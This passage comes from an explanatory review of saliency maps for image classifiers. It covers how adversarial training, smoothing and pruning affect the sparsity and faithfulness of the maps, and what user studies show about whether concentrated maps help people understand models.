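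The same doubt applies when training encourages the map to highlight a region that people have chosen. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues recorded which areas experts looked at when identifying birds, and penalised gradients outside those areas. The overlap between the top 5 per cent of the map and the top 5 per cent of the gaze record rose from 33.42 to 50.62 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.58 to 64.99 per cent. The training was designed to make the map more plausible, and one would have to cover the rest of the bird to find out whether the network had also stopped using it.

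### Smoothing the features inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with a small change to the network's structure. After the network's first block of layers, they blur each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mix the blurred maps with learned weights, and add the result to the original maps. The network trains with the filter in place and its gradient passes through the filter, unlike when a finished saliency map is blurred.

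The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training alone, and adversarial training with smoothing. A higher ROAD score means a larger drop in performance as the map's top pixels are removed. All figures are averages over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

| Dataset and method | Gini: ordinary | Gini: adversarial | Gini: with smoothing | ROAD: ordinary | ROAD: adversarial | ROAD: with smoothing |
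|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, simple gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, simple gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, simple gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, IG | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On CIFAR-10, sparsity and the ROAD score rose together. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training gave the largest increase in sparsity in the table, but the score hardly changed. On ImageNette, smoothing raised the simple gradient's score from 0.13 to 0.19 with almost no change in its Gini index, so something other than greater sparsity made that map better at ranking pixels.

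The effect on ImageNette's Gini index may be weak because the attacks could change each pixel by only 1/255, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets. Even so, accuracy fell the most on ImageNette.

The smoothing was mainly meant to make maps more stable. Adversarial training made maps change less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, but it worsened relative output stability, a measure that divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output. Smoothing improved that measure, though usually not to the level of ordinary training. The worse result after adversarial training is hard to interpret because a robust network's output changes less, so the ratio can rise even if the map is no less stable than before.

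### An exception on traffic signs

Adversarial training does not always make maps sparser. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, trained VGG-16 networks on two sets of traffic signs. On LISA, a set of American signs, adversarial training lowered the Gini index by 0.03 for the simple gradient, 0.05 for IG and 0.04 for SmoothGrad. On GTSRB, a set of German signs, it raised the index by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.03 for the same three methods.

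When the attacks were ten times stronger, the maps for LISA looked sparser to the researchers, but the index was still slightly lower than with ordinary training. Accuracy also fell from 97 to 93 per cent.

They suggest that the images' low resolution is the cause. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because both Chalasani and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues found clear increases in sparsity on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Traffic signs have simple shapes and strong colours, so the network may already have relied on few pixels, or it may have needed to combine more of the sign to resist attacks. The study tests neither idea. The result does show that other influences can outweigh the tendency in training that the L1 penalty describes.

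### Pruning

Pruning deletes a network's smallest or least useful weights, usually to save computation. A network with fewer connections might also rely on fewer features and so have clearer saliency maps.

In the ImageNette experiment that compared IG with the simple gradient, Suwal and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 in stages. At each stage they reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 86 per cent, even with 70 per cent of the weights removed.

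IG's maps became sparser until about 20 per cent of the weights had been pruned, but they did not become more faithful. Their ROAD curves stayed close to those of the unpruned network, and accuracy sometimes fell slightly more slowly at first, which indicates lower faithfulness. Faithfulness improved only beyond 30 per cent pruning and was highest at 50 to 70 per cent. By then sparsity had stopped rising, and the example maps looked noisier again.

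For the simple gradient, by contrast, sparsity peaked at about 10 per cent pruning and faithfulness at about 20 per cent, so light pruning improved both. But each stage involved a new training run, and changing the random seed alone can greatly alter a gradient map. Repeating every stage with several seeds would show how much pruning contributes to these differences.

The traffic-sign study found the opposite combination, with better ROAD results but no gain in the Gini index. Pruning after training left the index almost unchanged on LISA, and pruning before training lowered it. For SmoothGrad, the networks pruned before training had the steepest ROAD curves, although their Gini indices were 0.05 to 0.21 lower than the unpruned network's. The researchers still thought the pruned networks' maps looked sparser and clearer, especially around the outlines of a pedestrian sign, which is another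 case where visual impressions did not match the Gini index.

### Steep curves from fragile networks

A removal curve may be steeper after pruning because the pruned network is more sensitive to losing any pixels, not because its map is more faithful. Comparing two maps avoids this problem only if both come from the same network.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) checked for this in two vision transformers by also deleting pixels in random order. Pruning improved the deletion scores of both the saliency maps and the random orders, so the maps should be judged by how far they beat a random order. For DeiT-III, this margin was 0.18 before pruning, 0.14 with 70 per cent of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90 per cent removed. For DeiT-B, it fell from 0.14 to 0.10 and then to −0.01. The maps therefore became worse at finding the important pixels even though their deletion scores improved.

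The pruned networks were also fragile internally. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of DeiT-III's internal activations with their averages, the unpruned network kept 76 per cent of its accuracy. A network retrained on the labels after 70 per cent of its weights were pruned kept 50 per cent, and one with 90 per cent pruned kept 2 per cent.

Zhang also retrained a transformer without pruning it. On most of the measures, including several for saliency maps, retraining alone had at least as large an effect as pruning 70 per cent of the weights. Studies that prune and then retrain need this control, because effects that seem to come from pruning may come from the extra training.

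Pruning also did not make the network's decisions simpler. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of internal activations that could reproduce the network's decisions about that class with all other activations held at their averages. These sets contained 15.0 per cent of the activations in the unpruned DeiT-III and 15.6 to 15.9 per cent in the pruned versions. The study did not measure the sparsity of saliency maps, but it undermines the idea that a pruned network must have a simpler explanation.

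The traffic-sign results need a random-order control because the three networks pruned before training were also 3 to 6 points less accurate than the unpruned one. Their steep curves could reflect fragility, better maps or both, and testing each network with a random pixel order would show which. Bhusal and colleagues' ROAD scores need the same check, since adversarial training also changes how a network responds to missing pixels. DiffROAR is less prone to this problem because it uses the explained network only to rank the pixels.

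## Do people learn more from a concentrated map?

Removal tests evaluate saliency maps without involving the people who use them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and noted that automated quality scores typically don't match how well people perform with the maps. People can therefore learn little about the network from a map that ranks pixels well.

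### Clarity and omission

The argument for concentrated maps is that a short explanation is easier to read, remember and check. If a map marks only an otter's face, the reader can describe the explanation, recall it for the next otter and test it by covering the face. Forty faint patches of varying brightness are hard to describe, let alone test. Any usable explanation also has to leave something out. In *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) point out that a fully faithful attribution would be the entire network, which nobody can interpret. They add that more faithful attributions are usually harder to interpret, so their argument supports clear maps but not the claim that clear maps are more faithful.

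A map's clarity probably depends more on compactness than on sparsity. In the overinterpretation experiments, for example, people could rarely name the object from the scattered pixels that were enough for the network to classify the image.

The opposing argument is that a concentrated map can leave out secondary evidence. For the photograph that a network labelled "tennis racket", a map highlighting only the racket would be easy to remember, but it would not show that part of the player's shorts was enough to produce the same label. A concentrated map may therefore make people more confident without improving their understanding.

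Müller's review gives this worry some support. In one study, chess players could miss important features that the map did not highlight. In other studies, people copied an AI system's mistakes, particularly when the maps were easy to use.

Which argument matters more depends on what the reader wants from the map. User studies measure at least four outcomes: which map people prefer, how much they trust the model, whether they can predict its output, and whether they notice its errors. A map can improve one outcome and worsen another.

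### Preference and trust

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) asked 32 people to compare maps from two object detectors, which are programs that locate and name the objects in a picture. The maps covered 242 objects that both detectors had identified correctly. People preferred the more accurate detector's map in 50.2 per cent of responses and the other's in 27.4 per cent, so their preferences contained some information about which detector was better. But they may simply have liked maps that fitted the object, which is a judgement of plausibility.

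People do not always prefer the more compact map. In pilot tests reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), most participants preferred maps that traced object contours over maps built from whole patches.

Trust is a poor measure of learning because people can trust a model too much. According to Müller, saliency maps often increased self-reported trust without improving how well people and the AI performed together. But *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) found that attention-based explanations did not improve trust, while other explanations did.

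Maps should help people trust the model at the right times. In a 2023 study by Cau and others, which Müller describes, maps made people agree more often with the model's unconfident predictions and less often with its confident ones. Results were better in a study by Adebayo and others, which asked participants whether they would recommend a model for sale. Those who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one, although they did not fully reject the biased one. When the model's fault came from wrong labels or reset weights, participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

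### Predicting the model's output

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict what it will do with a new picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. Each participant looked at 14 photographs. For seven of them, they predicted whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would report a horse. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs together with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were predicting.

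Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045). The difference is about half a standard deviation, and the maps accounted for 6 per cent of the variation between participants (η² = 0.063). The maps helped the average person get less than one extra photograph right out of 14, and did not change how confident people felt.

Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes" would have done. That person would have been right 71 per cent of the time, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, wrongly in four of them. The participants did not know this proportion, but the comparison shows how little they could predict.

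The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to, and measured the share of answers that named something a map could highlight, such as legs or ears. It was 83.9 per cent with maps and 54.6 per cent without. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours, which can also affect a network. Because these are shares of each person's answers, a rise in one kind lowers the other, so it is unclear whether the maps drew attention away from general properties of the image.

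People also find it hard to tell from a map which of two areas matters more. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at IG and SmoothGrad maps of photographs with captions and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment did not test concentrated maps. Both methods have a reputation for scattered maps, so people might have done better with a concentrated one, but if it left out the weaker area, it could have made them more confident in a wrong answer.

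Colin and others (2022) found that how much saliency maps helped people depended on what they had to learn. Müller reports that participants predicted the network's output in each of three situations. Maps helped when the network relied on a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar types of leaf, but not when it kept confusing two similar species of fox.

Müller suggests that the maps failed in the last case because they looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. Greater concentration would not necessarily fix this. If the network relies on the fox's head for both right and wrong predictions, a sharper map of the head still doesn't show how the network used it.

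### Noticing errors

Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, their predictions were right for 79.4 per cent of the photographs in which the network found the animal, 46.9 per cent of those in which it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7 per cent of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be correct for 67.3 per cent of the photographs, but it was correct for only 42.9 per cent.

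The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2 and 43.8 per cent. These may cover only the group that saw maps. If so, the group without maps was right for only about 30 per cent of the missed animals, and the maps helped mostly with these photographs. But the study did not fully balance the order of the photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about particular kinds of outcome.

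Whether maps help with errors also depends on the task. Müller found that maps were usually more helpful for judging the AI when its prediction was wrong, but helped people classify images themselves only when the prediction was right. The evidence that maps help was most consistent for finding biases, where developers use them to see whether a network relies on something it should ignore.

For ordinary classification, a map can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2021 study by Nguyen and others, maps did not help people decide whether everyday photographs matched a label, and they made people less accurate on deliberately altered images from categories that are hard to tell apart. HIVE, a 2022 evaluation by Kim and others, found that maps could lead people to accept incorrect predictions. Its participants did better than chance when choosing between four predictions, but the options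 had names like "class 1", so only the maps distinguished them. Maps also led some doctors to see disease in normal images.

Müller's review includes 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation. On at least one measure, 55.3 per cent of them reported a positive effect, 29.8 per cent a negative effect and 70.2 per cent no effect. One study can count in all three groups, and the percentages do not measure how large the effects were. Another count covers the 38 studies that used more than one version of saliency map. Of these, 47.4 per cent found a difference between versions, 23.7 per cent found none and the rest did not compare them. Müller concludes that the explanation method had surprisingly little influence. The review covers studies found up to February 2024, so these figures may not describe how people work with newer models.

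### Two features or eight

The saliency map experiments described so far compared seeing a map with seeing none, or compared methods that differ in more than concentration, so none of them isolates the effect of concentration. The nearest controlled test is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), where a total of 3,800 participants across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

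The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the model's prediction. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. For the apartments in the main comparison, the two models gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

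The short explanation helped people predict the model's output. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors, by roughly 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with the other groups (calculated from the reported test statistics). Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made the largest errors, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations compared with the other groups, including people who saw no weights.

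Understanding the short model did not lead to better decisions. Participants followed it no more closely than a hidden model with eight features, although following the model exactly would have given better estimates on typical apartments. In the first experiment, they were more confident that the short model was right, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment showed no clear difference.

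Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes by including an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than those who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The number of features had no strong effect on the size of the correction. No such harm appeared in the third experiment, in which people first gave their own estimates.

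The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights overloaded them with information. In the fourth experiment, a warning about the layout removed the difference between people who saw the weights and people who did not. But that experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are not much information. A visible calculation may instead make the price seem justified until something draws attention to the problem. Either way, keeping the explanation short did not prevent the harm.

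These results may not carry over to pixels. The two-feature explanation was complete because the model ignored the other six features, but a sparse saliency map of an ordinary network usually omits pixels that have some effect. The weights also applied to every apartment, while a saliency map describes one image, and the reader has to guess what applies to the next. Alqaraawi and colleagues similarly object to generalising from an earlier version of this work, because predicting a linear model's output takes only simple arithmetic. People also group pixels into heads, wheels and backgrounds rather than reading each one as a separate feature, so a compact map with many bright pixels may be simpler to them than a sparse one.

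*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) makes the comparison with images. Participants saw features from either a sparse or a dense final layer, then tried to identify which image the network would give the highest probability for a class. This is closer to the question of concentrated maps, but the study changes the network's final layer rather than the map of a fixed network.

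A direct test would show different people the same network's map of the same image, with different amounts of the weaker attribution removed. The test could use the task from Shitole and colleagues' user study, which compared attention graphs with two kinds of saliency map. Participants chose which of two new sets of patches would give the network more confidence. With a concentrated map, people might find the strongest patches faster but do worse when both sets contain only secondary evidence.

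### Does a sparse map take less effort?

In *Explaining What Machines See*, a review of explanations for object detectors, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) list sparsity under "cognitive relief", an explanation's ability to reduce the user's mental burden. They measure sparsity with the maximum-to-mean ratio. In their view, when the ratio is high, the reader has less information to take in and so faces less ambiguity.

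The only source they cite for this is the journal version of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. In the 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues aimed to improve faithfulness and plausibility, not to measure mental effort. They recorded where people looked while searching road scenes for vehicles, with 49 participants for one set of pictures and 27 for another, and used similar recordings of people naming objects. The participants viewed photographs, not saliency maps, so their eye movements cannot show how hard a map is to read.

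Results from the method trained on these recordings also give little reason to assume that easier-to-read maps are more faithful. The method made maps more similar to human attention for both image classifiers and object detectors, but the maps became less faithful for the classifiers and more faithful for the detectors.

The ratio is a doubtful measure of effort because it doesn't reflect faint saliency spread evenly across the map, which a reader would have to look past. Timing people as they use the maps would measure effort more directly. Only 14.7 per cent of the studies in Müller's review measured how long people took, and some studies found that maps slowed people down or overloaded them compared with no explanation.
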